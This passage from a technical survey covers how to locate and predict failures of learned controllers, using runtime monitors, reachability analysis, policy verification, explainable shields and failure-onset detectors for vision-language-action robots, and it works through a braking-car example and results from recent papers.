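Forecasting also makes the location uncertain. Suppose 8, 12, 9, 13 and 9 are predicted speeds, and each could be wrong by up to 1.5 in either direction. The second and fourth steps will then certainly break the limit of 10, and the first will certainly respect it. The third and fifth might break it, since a predicted 9 could turn out to be 10.5. Labeling every step this way requires an error bound that holds for all steps at once and covers errors in both directions. A conformal threshold that limits only optimistic errors can show that a step is safe, but not that it will break the limit.

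Unlike a recorded violation, a predicted one may move or disappear in the next forecast. An alert based on a forecast should therefore record both the time the monitor made the forecast and the times at which it predicted a violation.

### When the monitor has only images

These methods assume that the monitor can read quantities such as speed and distance. If it has only images, it must estimate these quantities, and errors in the estimates affect which moments it can identify.

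*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids forecasts by using rules about the past, such as "the front was clear at each of the last 16 steps". It compares two monitors. One estimates seven quantities at every step, including clearance in several directions, and stores them. The other directly estimates 70 summaries of the recent past, such as the smallest front clearance over the last 16 steps. Only the stored values show when the clearance was smallest.

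Both monitors use conformal prediction to calculate an allowance for error. They subtract it from the estimated robustness to get a lower bound, and certify the rule as satisfied if that bound is positive. A smaller allowance lets them certify more moments. The researchers calculated the allowance for two guarantees, one that the bound is correct at a randomly chosen moment and one that it is correct throughout the run. Each guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%. The table gives the allowances for the front-clearance rule in a simulated pedestrian crossing and in recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company.

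| Test | Guarantee | Steps covered by the rule | Summaries | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Random moment | Last 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Crossing | Random moment | Last 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Crossing | Whole run | Last 16 | 5.61 | 6.67 |
| Waymo | Random moment | Last 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Waymo | Random moment | Last 16 | 1.91 | 2.94 |
| Waymo | Whole run | Last 16 | 8.78 | 4.27 |

If the guarantee only has to hold at a random moment, storing values for each step is a disadvantage over long periods. But comparing all the moments in a run requires a guarantee for the whole run, and there stored values did much better on the Waymo data and only slightly worse at the crossing.

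The monitors certify fewer moments under the stronger guarantee. At the crossing, the 16-step rule held practically all the time. With the guarantee for a random moment, the monitor using summaries certified 87.4% of moments and the one using stored values certified 60.0%. With the guarantee for the whole run, both certified only about 36%. The rest were "uncertain", which does not mean they broke the rule, so these monitors are better at ruling out violations than at finding them. The Waymo test used simplified overhead images drawn from the traffic data, so it does not show how well the monitors would work with real camera footage.

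Some requirements, such as "the gripper must not be holding the object", are hard to express as distances or speeds. For these, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares images. A pre-trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of the desired situation, and the condition holds while the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image.

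In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the distance limit is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three frames satisfy the condition, and the fourth, in which the robot grasps the object, breaks it. As with speed limits, the alert applies to the whole run so far and does not identify which frame broke the condition.

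Kapoor and colleagues measured the monitor's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect monitor. It scored between 0.80 and 0.85 for a simulated car that had to reach or avoid certain places. In three simulated tasks with robot arms, it averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two existing methods. On recordings of real robots, it scored 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024 that answers questions about images. The monitor also found the correct order of the robot's actions in four of five recordings. It failed on the fifth because different stages of the task had similar embeddings.

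A large distance shows that a frame no longer resembles the reference images, but it doesn't show which object or part of the image made the difference. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these conditions.

### The breach and the controller's mistake

The signals in the rule determine what these methods can locate. If the rule only forbids contact with the wall, the violation is at 5.5 s and the only signal involved is the gap. With the braking rule, they return the interval from 2.5 s to 3.5 s, which is much closer to the controller's mistake, but only because whoever wrote the rule already knew that late braking was dangerous.

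Even this interval does not show that the controller was at fault, because a different defect could produce the same run, as with the faulty distance sensor described earlier. If the controller had ordered full braking at 2.5 s but the brakes had not responded until 3.5 s, the diagnosis would have been the same. Zhang and colleagues use "causation" to mean how signal values determine whether a run satisfies a rule. They do not test whether a different action would have prevented the crash.

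Recording the brake command as well would distinguish the two cases. An engineer could write one rule requiring the command within half a second and another requiring the brakes to respond promptly to it. The late controller would break the first rule, and the faulty brakes would break the second. For the late controller, the diagnosis would show that the command was missing between 2.5 s and 3.5 s. It still would not show that the network ignores speed, or which other starting states would lead it to brake too late.

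## From which states will the controller reach an unsafe state?

A diagnosis of the braking car's crash covers one run. The same controller may crash from thousands of other combinations of gap and speed. An engineer can use reachability analysis to look for them with much less simulation than simulating a run from every combination, because it follows whole sets of states at once.

The analysis can work in either direction. The forward reachable set at step k contains every state that the closed loop can be in after k steps. If X(0) is the set of possible starting states, then

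X(k+1) = {f(x, π(x)) : x in X(k)}.

The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the closed loop enters the unsafe set within a given time, called the horizon. It therefore locates the failing states, including those that no test has reached, whereas forward sets show how soon a failure could happen from the starting states that matter in practice.

### The smallest future margin

To find the tube, one calculates a value V for each state, which is the smallest safety margin the system will have between now and the horizon. A state belongs to the tube if its value is zero or less. If h(x) is the safety margin in state x and k is the number of steps left, then

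V(x, 0) = h(x),

V(x, k) = min(h(x), V(f(x, π(x)), k − 1)).

The second line compares the present margin with the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The calculation for k − 1 steps already gives that smallest margin, so each extra step takes only one comparison per state. A simulation would have to replay the rest of the run every time.

In continuous time, the same rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If T is the end of the horizon and F(x, π(x)) is the rate at which the state changes, then

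min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · F(x, π(x)), h(x) − V(x, t)} = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x).

The first term is the rate of change of V along the trajectory. The second is the present margin minus the smallest margin from now on. Neither can be negative, and at least one must be zero. V therefore stays constant while the smallest margin is still to come, and equals the present margin when that margin is the smallest.

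If the model lets the braking car drive through the wall, the car would come to rest 10 m past the point of contact, so V is −10 m from the start of the run until the car stops. This assumes that the horizon includes the crash. With a 5 s horizon, the tube would leave out the starting state, because the impact comes at 5.5 s.

### States that no controller could save

This tube takes the controller as given. To find the inevitable collision states, from which every controller would fail, one replaces the controller's action with the best action available:

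V*(x, k) = min(h(x), max over actions u of V*(f(x, u), k − 1)).

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate this value in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* for a small car that must stay on a race track. As the car goes faster, the region in which it can stay safe shrinks away from the edges of the track, because it needs more room to stop or turn.

The car needs at least v²/10 metres to stop, so any controller fails if the gap d is smaller than that, and V* = d − v²/10. The learned controller achieves the same value when the gap is below 30 m, because it also brakes fully there. Above 30 m, it keeps its speed until the gap shrinks to 30 m, so its value is 30 − v²/10 whatever the initial gap. This value is negative at speeds above 17.3 m/s, the limit found earlier. The table compares the two values during the run.

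| Time | Gap | Speed | Value under this controller | Value under the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 20 m/s | −10 m | 60 m |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 20 m/s | −10 m | 10 m |
| 3.0 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | −10 m | 0 m |
| 3.5 s | 30 m | 20 m/s | −10 m | −10 m |
| 4.5 s | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | −10 m | −10 m |

The car started in a state from which its own controller would reach an unsafe state. From 3.0 s onward, no controller could have prevented this.

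The controller is at fault only in the states that lie inside the first region and outside the second, which are those with a speed above 17.3 m/s and a gap of at least v²/10. For example, at 18 m/s with a gap of 35 m, the car could stop in 32.4 m, but this controller will crash. At 20 m/s with the same gap, no controller can prevent the crash. Among all states with a gap of up to 100 m and a speed of up to 20 m/s, every controller fails in 13.3%, and this one fails in another 8.7%. These percentages are shares of the area on a chart of gap against speed, so they don't measure how often a real car would be in such a state.

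An engineer needs both regions to find the states where retraining could help. Those states, which include the starting state, are in the controller's own tube but outside the region for the best controller. Retraining cannot remove the states inside that region, because no controller could avoid an unsafe state from there.

### The earliest possible violation

Suppose the car starts between 95 m and 105 m from the wall, at a speed between 19 m/s and 21 m/s. It hits the wall after 4.9 s if it starts at the nearest point and highest speed, and after 6.2 s if it starts at the farthest point and lowest speed. Forward sets calculated step by step will first touch the unsafe set at 4.9 s, the earliest possible violation time.

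Exact forward sets usually have complicated shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. The enclosure contains every state the system can reach, so if it never touches the unsafe set, the system is safe. But it also contains states the system cannot reach, and these can produce false violations.

For example, suppose the car starts exactly 100 m from the wall at a speed between 15 m/s and 17 m/s. It always stops at least 1.1 m from the wall. After 5 s, the car that started at 17 m/s is 16.9 m from the wall and doing 12.6 m/s. The car that started at 15 m/s began braking later, so it is 25.3 m away and doing 13.3 m/s. The smallest box around these states also contains the state 16.9 m away at 13.3 m/s, from which a car would need 17.8 m to stop. The analysis will therefore report a crash, even though no car that started in this range of speeds is in that state.

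Such errors can build up from step to step. But Wang and colleagues note that the computation needed for forward analysis with some kinds of shape grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid of states grows exponentially.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how many false violations such an analysis produces. Their program checks controllers that are decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests such as "is the gap below 30 m?", so it divides the states into boxes with one action each. The program cuts the current set of states along the edges of these boxes, moves each piece forward under its action and checks whether any piece has left the safe set. A neural network has no such boxes, so its actions are harder to enclose.

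In one test, a car had to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. The researchers divided its starting positions into 16,384 intervals and tried to prove that the car would succeed from each. They found a real run that failed in 98.6% of the intervals where they had no proof, so at most 1.4% of the reported failures were false.

König and colleagues measured the error of single steps for the cart that balances a pole. The typical box was at most 0.02% wider than necessary, but even a slightly oversized box can overlap a neighbouring region of the tree and produce an additional piece with a different action. It is less clear how many false violations this causes over a whole run. They argue that there are few, because retraining on the reported regions improved the controllers, but this evidence is indirect. During retraining, 40 of 48 series of checks ended because the program ran out of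 memory, and none of the 48 proved the cart safe for all 200 steps.

The analysis also found failures that ordinary testing would probably miss. Six controllers for the cart had near-perfect average scores, but the program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. For another, the researchers sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 from which the pole fell or the cart left its track. A test of 1,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

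### Tracing a violation back

Preventing a violation requires intervening before the set in which it first appears, so VESPA records the actions that led to each set. When part of a set lies outside the safe region, VESPA takes that part and undoes the recorded actions one at a time, starting with the most recent. This gives a region of earlier states from which the controller is heading for the violation.

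For the braking car, this method would start at the impact, where the gap is zero and the speed is 10 m/s. Undoing one second of braking gives a gap of 12.5 m and a speed of 15 m/s. Undoing two seconds gives 30 m and 20 m/s. In both of these earlier states, the collision is already unavoidable. A different action would have prevented it only in a state more than 2.5 s before the impact.

VESPA's user must choose how many steps to go back from a failure. König and colleagues chose 10 steps for the cart and all 200 for the car in the valley, where the failure is apparent only when time runs out. The region VESPA returns may therefore be too late to be useful or earlier than necessary. For a small system, the user could check this with V*, which shows the earlier states from which a better controller could still have avoided the failure. König and colleagues used the regions as starting points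 for retraining.

### Finding the images that lead to failure

These calculations require the controller's output in each state. If the controller takes a gap and a speed as input, one can pass those values directly to the network. If it uses a camera, one needs the image that the camera would record in that state, and no formula provides it.

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) get the images from a simulator. Standard programs for solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation work on a grid of states, so they need the controller's action only at the grid points. For each point, the simulator renders the image, and the network computes an action from it. The program stores these actions and then uses them to calculate the tube.

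The paper's main example is a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. A camera on the right wing supplies images to a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The run fails if the aircraft gets 10 m or more from the centreline. The state consists of the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading. The grid has 101 values for each, which gives about a million states.

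The researchers calculated one tube with the network and another in which the steering formula received the true distance and heading. The second tube lay entirely inside the first, so the states in the first tube but not the second fail because of the network's estimates. A comparison with the best controller would also count weaknesses in the steering formula. An engineer could use the same method on a braking car with a camera to separate failures caused by errors in the estimated gap from those caused by the 30 m rule.

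The shape of the tube then led them to several problems:

- Many additional failures began near the edge of the runway with the aircraft facing outwards. The camera saw little of the runway there, and the network's estimates were poor.
- The tube was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees more of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.
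- At a position 110 m along the runway, the tube had an unexpected bulge. In a simulated run from there, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway.

To check the last explanation, Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour in the simulated images, and the aircraft then taxied successfully from the same state. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was hard to see. When the researchers gradually brightened only the marking in a night-time image, the network's error grew. At 190 m, however, some states near the left edge failed only at night, because the centreline was too dark.

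The analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. The researchers estimated that simulating a run from every state on the grid would take 67.5 days. Random search needed 145 simulated runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

They also analysed a wheeled robot that drives through an office using a camera. They calculated the states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, and treated the rest as failures. The state has five variables, and the grid had about 24 million points. The analysis took 6.5 days, whereas simulation would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. The robot cut corners too closely near furniture, tried to drive through gaps narrower than its body and drove into one particular wall. When the researchers changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network planned a feasible route. The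 network also ignored a glass door, because the camera could see the floor through it.

An image from a state in the tube did not necessarily mislead the network. The braking car's first reading, a gap of 100 m, comes from a state in its tube, but leaving the brakes off then did no harm. The tube narrows the search to certain states, but someone still has to simulate runs from them to find the image that misled the network. Chakraborty and Bansal did this by hand and list automating it as future work.

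The result also depends on the grid and the simulator. The calculation may miss a failure that occurs only between grid points. If the simulator omits a marking that is on the real runway, the tube will not show any bulge that marking would cause.

### More weather, more variables

Each of those tubes applies to one time of day. Adding the time of day and the weather as variables makes the grid much larger, so *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaces the grid with a second neural network. This network takes the state, these conditions and the time as inputs and outputs the value V. Its training error has one term for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, evaluated at about a million sampled points, and one for the condition that V equals the safety margin at the end of the horizon.

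The researchers applied the method to the taxiing aircraft in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies, with a horizon of 10 s. It found the same problems as the grid, including the runway marking. The evening tube resembled the morning one, even though the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in the evening. Clouds also made little difference. The researchers attribute this to a step that averages and shrinks each image before the network receives it, which removes much of the change in colour.

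At this size, the neural method took about 15 hours, modestly less than the 19 or so a grid would have taken. The researchers trained a separate value network for each of five runways because training a single network for all of them was unstable.

A grid becomes impossible with more variables. At 101 values per variable, 13 variables would need about 10²⁶ points. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) calculated values for systems with up to 80 variables. The method starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards in short windows of time. It trains a separate network for each window, then freezes that network and uses it as the starting point for the window just before it in time.

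Their values assume the best controller facing the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind. They therefore identify states from which no controller can guarantee safety, but not the weaknesses of a particular controller. The table compares the new method with DeepReachMPC, an earlier neural method.

| System | Method | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
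| Drone flying through a gate, 13 variables | New method | 0.14% | 20.44% |
| | DeepReachMPC | 1.95% | 78.40% |
| Network of linked units, 40 variables | New method | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| | DeepReachMPC | 2.65% | under 0.01% |
| Network of linked units, 80 variables | New method | 2.10% | under 0.01% |
| | DeepReachMPC | 2.12% | under 0.01% |

Someone who uses such a value to locate failures would miss the states in the third column and waste time on those in the fourth. For the drone, the new method wrongly marked as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which the drone succeeded. The 0.14% figure is low, but the drone failed from about 95% of the starting states, many of them hopeless, so even a small share of these adds up. An estimated 3% to 4% of the states that the method called safe were failures.

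The results for 40 and 80 variables show that the method can handle large systems, but these networks have a special structure that allows an exact solution, which the researchers used to check the predictions. For the drone they had no exact solution, so they checked the predictions against runs of the controller that the method had learned. If that controller fails where a better one would succeed, the check counts the state as a failure.

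In a fourth test, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck. The method predicted success from every starting state, and 286 of the 100,000 runs failed. It therefore predicted 100% of the failures as successes, but its predictions were wrong in less than 0.3% of the runs.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted safe region they could confirm statistically. They kept only states whose predicted value was high enough to be nearly certain that at most 1% of the kept states would fail. For the drone, the method classified 3.73% of all states as safe, and they could confirm a region covering 3.65% of all states. For DeepReachMPC, they could not confirm any part of the predicted safe region.

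### Unsafe outputs in a single step

A different approach leaves out the physics and looks for inputs that make the network choose a forbidden action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe methods that list all such inputs. If N is the network, X the inputs to be checked and Y the set of forbidden outputs, the aim is to find

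{x in X : N(x) in Y}.

Most of these methods use branch and bound. The program takes a box of inputs and calculates limits on the network's output. If every output within those limits is forbidden, it adds the box to the list of unsafe boxes. If none is, it discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on each part.

Suppose an engineer wants to know at which gaps, up to 50 m, the braking controller keeps the brakes off. The correct answer is 30 m to 50 m. The program splits the range at 25 m and discards the lower half, where the controller always brakes. It splits the upper half at 37.5 m and lists everything above that. A third split, at 31.25 m, adds the gaps between 31.25 m and 37.5 m. The program has now found 94% of the forbidden region, and only the range from 25 m to 31.25 m is undecided.

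With many inputs and a large network, the number of boxes can grow exponentially. Even deciding whether a single forbidden output exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and an exact list is harder still. Faster methods therefore accept an incomplete list. Some also accept a small error, so that a few harmless inputs may be on it. Marzari and colleagues give these results for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and for Dubins rejoin, in which one aircraft has to join another in formation:

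| Task | Method | Share of the forbidden region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, finding 90% of the region instead of all of it made the search about 500 times faster with PREMAP and about 20,000 times faster with RF-ProVe. On two other tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the faster methods found only 75% to 77% of the region.

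These figures describe single decisions, and a forbidden action in one step does not always lead to a violation. At 40 m and 10 m/s, the braking controller keeps the brakes off, but the car can still stop easily. Missing a real crash is a more dangerous error. If the rule is "brake fully at 30 m or less", the controller obeys it for every possible input, so the list is empty, but the car still crashes at 20 m/s.

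Finding out which of the listed inputs matter requires including the physics again and checking whether the corresponding states lie in the tube. Marzari and colleagues report that methods for whole trajectories still lack standard benchmarks, and that the growing number of possible states is the main obstacle. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how completely anyone can list closed-loop failures.

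### Turning regions into rules

A tube with a million grid points is hard to read, and with more than three variables it is also hard to draw. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes risky regions with short rules. The method starts from a shield, a program that blocks a learned controller's actions when they are too risky. A shield is usually a large table listing the permitted actions for each state.

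To build the shield, they need a model of the system with a limited number of states and actions. They define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the system takes this action now and the safest available actions from then on. A threshold then divides the states into four groups:

- In a safe state, every action has an acceptable risk.
- In a critical state, some actions are acceptable and others are not.
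- In a dangerous state, every action is too risky, but no violation has happened yet.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has happened.

Suppose the braking car can choose every half second whether to brake fully or coast, and no risk is acceptable. At 20 m/s, coasting for half a second uses up 10 m of the gap. A gap of 50 m or more is then safe, a gap from 40 m to 50 m is critical, and a gap below 40 m is dangerous.

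The researchers train a decision tree to sort every state into its group without error. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in a given part of the first tree. If someone asks why the shield forbids an action, the program shows a set of likely runs in which that action leads to a violation even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and then even braking cannot prevent a collision.

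The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change its speed, the table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, the tree for the four groups had 57, and the trees for the permitted actions had 45 on average. For one version of the taxiing task, the table had 1,105 entries and the tree for the four groups had 21 nodes. Rieder and colleagues judge how understandable a tree is by its size, but they have not yet tested the trees with users. Even an exact tree with 57 nodes may be hard to follow.

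The groups are based on how dangerous a situation is under the safest possible behaviour, so they can't be used to predict what a particular learned controller will do. The braking car's starting state is "safe" in this sense, although the car is about to crash. But one could train a tree the same way on a fixed controller's tube.

The length of the rules depends on the quantities they can use. Below 30 m, the edge of the braking car's tube is a curve, and a tree that tests only gap and speed would need many small steps to follow it. Rieder and colleagues let users add their own quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. If the stopping distance is added, one rule describes the whole tube: the car will crash if its stopping distance is greater than the gap or greater than 30 m.

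## When does a failure begin?

Reachability analysis counts the braking car's starting state as a failing state, although the car was still driving normally, so it does not show when the car's behaviour went wrong. Much recent research on this question concerns robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One such model, π0.5, controlled the robot arm in Cao and colleagues' tests.

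In this research, "failure" usually means that the robot did not complete its task in the time allowed. A robot that freezes in mid-air has failed, although it may be safe, while one that knocks over a glass and then finishes its task has succeeded. The methods can also be applied to safety failures, because they need only a label for each run or step, and an engineer could label runs by whether the arm left its workspace. However, the reported error rates do not apply to safety failures. The onset also matters more for task failures than for crashes, because a task failure is recorded only when time runs out.

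### What a label for the whole run teaches

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict failures from a controller's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces a movement. The detector, also called SAFE, outputs a failure score at every step. Its training data contain only one label per run, success or failure, which training applies to every step.

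In one version, the network produces a number g between 0 and 1 at each step, and the score s(t) is the sum of these numbers so far. The training error is

sum over failed runs of Σ (t − s(t)) + sum over successful runs of Σ s(t),

where Σ adds up all the steps t of a run. The error is smallest if g is 1 throughout every failed run and 0 throughout every successful one. Since g(1) is part of every later score, it counts 100 times in a run of 100 steps, whereas g(100) counts once. The training therefore puts the most weight on the opening steps, when many robots that later fail are still doing well.

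The other version has a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly. If half of the training runs fail and all of them begin alike, the best score it can give at the first step is 0.5. The score rises later if the features become more like those of failed runs than those of successful ones. It estimates how likely the run is to fail, not whether the failure has begun.

Suppose someone trained such a detector on the braking car, with the gap and the speed as its features. Every approach above 17.3 m/s ends in a crash, so the detector would learn to score these runs high from the first step to the last. It would predict every crash correctly, but its score would not change at the moment the car should have braked.

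A robot's features often change when something goes wrong. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the robot drops a pot, and its features then move into a region typical of failed runs. A detector can therefore react to an unlabelled onset, although its training does not require this.

Gu and colleagues measured accuracy with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the two versions averaged 78.0% and 77.0% on tasks absent from training, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 64% on such tasks. The measure uses only the highest score in each run, so it does not measure timing.

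Run length can also distort the results. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, a run stops when the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing scores.

### Labelling the steps

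In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) recorded 500 runs for each of three controllers, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, on ten long LIBERO tasks. They inspected each run frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. If the robot recovered and finished, they also marked the recovery, so a successful run can contain failing steps.

The FailureSpot detector also uses the controller's internal features, but it learns from labels for individual steps. These labels take a lot of work to produce, so it learns in two stages, and people have to label only a few runs.

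The first stage uses provisional labels that a program calculates from the planned movements. At each step, π0 plans 50 movements, performs five and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a(t, j) is the j-th movement in the plan made at step t, and K is the number of movements performed before replanning, the disagreement between two plans is

c(t) = (1/M) × sum over j = 1, …, M of |a(t−1, K+j) − a(t, j)|,

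where M is the number of overlapping movements compared, five for π0. The program adds the average size of the movements, includes a smoothed version of each quantity and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. A high value is treated as a sign of failure.

The second stage selects the runs on which the detector is least certain. If p is its estimated probability of failure at a step, its uncertainty there is

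H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5. The program averages this over each run, and people label the runs with the highest averages. The limit was 15% of the runs, which is fewer than 25 for each controller.

The table shows how well each detector ranked failing steps above normal ones on seven tasks not used in training. The figures are again ROC-AUC, but computed over steps instead of runs.

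| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed scores | 76.6% | 81.9% | 64.7% |
| SAFE, with memory | 70.0% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| FailureSpot, without memory | 90.5% | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| FailureSpot, with memory | 84.3% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| Step labels only, without memory | 61.8% | 78.6% | 38.0% |

On these new tasks, step labels helped a great deal with π0, less with π0-FAST and not at all with OpenVLA. The last row shows that such a small number of labels is not enough without the first stage.

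The provisional labels were also inadequate by themselves. A detector without memory, trained only on these labels, averaged 71.1% across familiar and new tasks for π0-FAST, 57.1% for OpenVLA and a worse-than-guessing 33.7% for π0. The differences probably reflect how each controller fails. π0-FAST often swings its arm widely, which produces the large values that the program treats as failure. OpenVLA tends to freeze and π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, so their movements can look calm and consistent.

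Even the step-level figures do not measure how far the detected onset is from the true one. Failing steps usually come late in a run, so a detector that only counted steps would again do fairly well.

### Three definitions and one missed grasp

Ma and colleagues place the onset at the first clear deviation from the task. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which presents the detector VLA-TUG, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use the earliest point at which the mistake responsible for the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, they use the moment when a human operator would take over. If the robot is merely too slow, they use the end of the run.

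In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which a robot has to recover from a failure. They place the failure's onset at the earliest visible moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters for the task. Their formal definition also requires that the current plan would not complete the task but some other behaviour still could.

Suppose a robot has 20 seconds to put a bowl on a plate:

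| Time | Event | Who could place the onset here |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The gripper comes down well to the side of the bowl | Ma and colleagues |
| 5 s | It closes on air | Liu and colleagues |
| 7 s | It tries again and misses | |
| 9 s | A third attempt knocks the bowl onto its side | Podolinsky and colleagues |
| 12 s | The bowl rolls off the table, out of reach | |
| 20 s | Time runs out | |

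An alarm at 6 s would be two seconds late by the first standard, one second late by Liu and colleagues' standard, and three seconds early by Podolinsky and colleagues' standard.

Each definition also requires some judgement. Someone applying the VLA-TUG definition might blame the first miss instead of the tipped bowl. The formal definition in LIBERO-Recover could also give 9 s, because until then simply trying again might have worked. If the third attempt had succeeded and the robot had finished its task, Ma and colleagues would have labelled the steps from 4 s to 9 s as failing, but VLA-TUG's labels would have contained no failure, because they give failure times only for failed runs.

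For safety, the choice of onset should depend on the harm to be prevented. If the bowl must not fall, the violation occurs at 12 s, and the tipping at 9 s is probably a more useful onset than the harmless miss at 5 s.

### Early alarms and accurate ones

The most direct measure of onset error is the alarm time minus the labelled onset, calculated for each run. Gu et al. and Ma et al. instead compare the average alarm time with the average labelled onset, which can hide large errors. If the onset is at step 100 in two runs and the alarms come at steps 60 and 140, both averages are 100, although each alarm is 40 steps off.

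Podolinsky and colleagues measure the share of failed runs in which the first alarm comes at or before the onset. They plot this share against the share of successful runs with a false alarm, and calculate the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. They score each run separately, but an alarm in the first step counts as much as one just before the onset.

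They used it to compare four ways of labelling the steps of a failed run. The detectors monitored GR00T, another vision-language-action model, on simulated tasks. Some were new tasks of a familiar kind, some combined familiar elements in new ways, and some required an entirely new skill.

| Steps labelled as failure | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset, with later steps left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
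| Only the last 2.4 s before the onset, with later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| All steps, as in SAFE | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 s before the onset and all later steps | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The best labelling for early warning treats even the normal beginning of a failed run as failure. It leaves out what happens after the mistake, so the detector has to learn from signs that come before it. But such a detector is not trained to change its score at the onset. The labelling in the last row comes closest to marking the onset, but it gave the worst early warning. An engineer who wants both early warning and the time of onset may need one detector to raise the alarm and another to locate the onset afterwards.

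This difference also affects comparisons between detectors. In these tests, FailureSpot scored 19.6 on new skills, while VLA-TUG scored 39.0. Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild FailureSpot from its description because its code was not public. Their measure also gives no credit for an alarm just after the onset, and FailureSpot is trained on labels that mark the steps before the onset as normal.

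Conformal thresholds set on successful runs limit only false alarms. Onset labels make it possible to also guarantee a minimum share of early detections. Podolinsky and colleagues also test each possible threshold on labelled failures, and accept it only if the evidence supports both guarantees. If no threshold passes, the method gives none.

With a limit of 20% false alarms and a minimum of 35% early detections, it found a threshold in seven of 14 experiments. In all seven, both the limit and the minimum were met on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, which the guarantee does not cover, the false-alarm limit was met in five and the early-detection minimum in four.

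### Onset labels written by models

Labelling videos by hand is slow, so some researchers use models that can interpret video. Podolinsky and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the whole run to estimate when the failure happened, then a slowed clip around that time to pick a single frame. This costs about one cent per failed run. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, which gives the start of the failure to a tenth of a second.

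A time given to a tenth of a second may still be wrong by several seconds. Liu and colleagues report checking a sample of the model's annotations by hand, which can catch gross errors. To judge the accuracy of an onset time, a reader would also want to know how much the model and a person typically differ, and how much two people differ when they label the same run. If two people typically differ by a second, a detector's half-second error could come from the labels rather than the detector.

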